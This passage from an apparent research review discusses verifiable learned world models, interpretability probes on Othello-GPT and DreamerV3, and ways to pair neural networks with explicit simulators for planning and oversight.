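Another proposal is to make learned world models verifiable from the start. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) outlines an agent that learns a simplified model of its environment and estimates how reliable that model is in each region. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned the main corridor of a warehouse and notices a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there. A verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

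This addresses the problem of unseen states directly, because the agent would have a record of where its model is untested. But Delgrange presents a research agenda, not a working system. Current estimates of a model's error are often conservative and rely on the agent having already explored everywhere, which it has not done in the case of the shortcut.

Delgrange also suggests that when an agent meets something new, a language model could write a world model as a program in a formal language. A verifier would look for counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. This may well be the more practical plan, but it would produce a designed simulator written by an AI system, and nobody would need to read the network's own world model.

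### Uses that need less than a full replacement

A network could help find mistakes in a simulator. If it repeatedly predicts moves that the simulator forbids, the simulator may be missing a rule. Othello-GPT's top prediction was almost never illegal, so predicted moves are a better signal than complete decoded boards, which contain too many errors. The network would have to learn from records of the real system. A program generated the random games for Othello-GPT, so a network trained on them would reproduce any mistakes in that program. For the same reason, the labels for a probe should not come from the simulator under test.

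The chess results suggest that an overseer could also compare the decoded state with the agent's action and stop the agent when the two conflict. This requires a separate statement of the rules, but not a complete simulator. The overseer would also need to measure how often the probe is wrong in the situations where the agent will work, because each error could stop a good action or let a bad one through.

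A planner might use a probe to decide when to stop relying on predictions and check the real world. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, trained a probe on a small version of DreamerV3 to detect whether its recent predictions had gone badly. When the agent could check reality on 30% of steps, the probe caught 82% of the steps that needed checking on the pole-and-cart task, compared with 77% for a method based on errors in the model's reconstructed observations. The probe also did better than that method on the pendulum, but worse on the arm. A simpler measure, the gap between the model's predictions and the actual observations, did as well as the probe on the cart and slightly better on the pendulum. Anyone using such a probe would first need to show that it beats this simpler measure on their task.

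Brodjian and colleagues suggest having a simulator keep the state and rules while a generative model fills in the details. In a virtual house, the simulator could record that a door is locked, and the network could draw the room around it. The network would have to incorporate the simulator's state reliably. In Rayworld, editing continuous positions with probes failed, but editing them with the inverse map worked. Engineers would need such a map for every quantity the simulator controls, and a check that the generated details never contradict the recorded state.

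Extraction could supply a first draft of a simulator for a domain that has data but no written rules. Experts would read the draft, compare it with what they know, test it on new cases and correct it, and the agent would then plan with the corrected program. The methods would first have to work on tasks much larger than lists of 20 numbers, and someone would have to write down what the program must get right.
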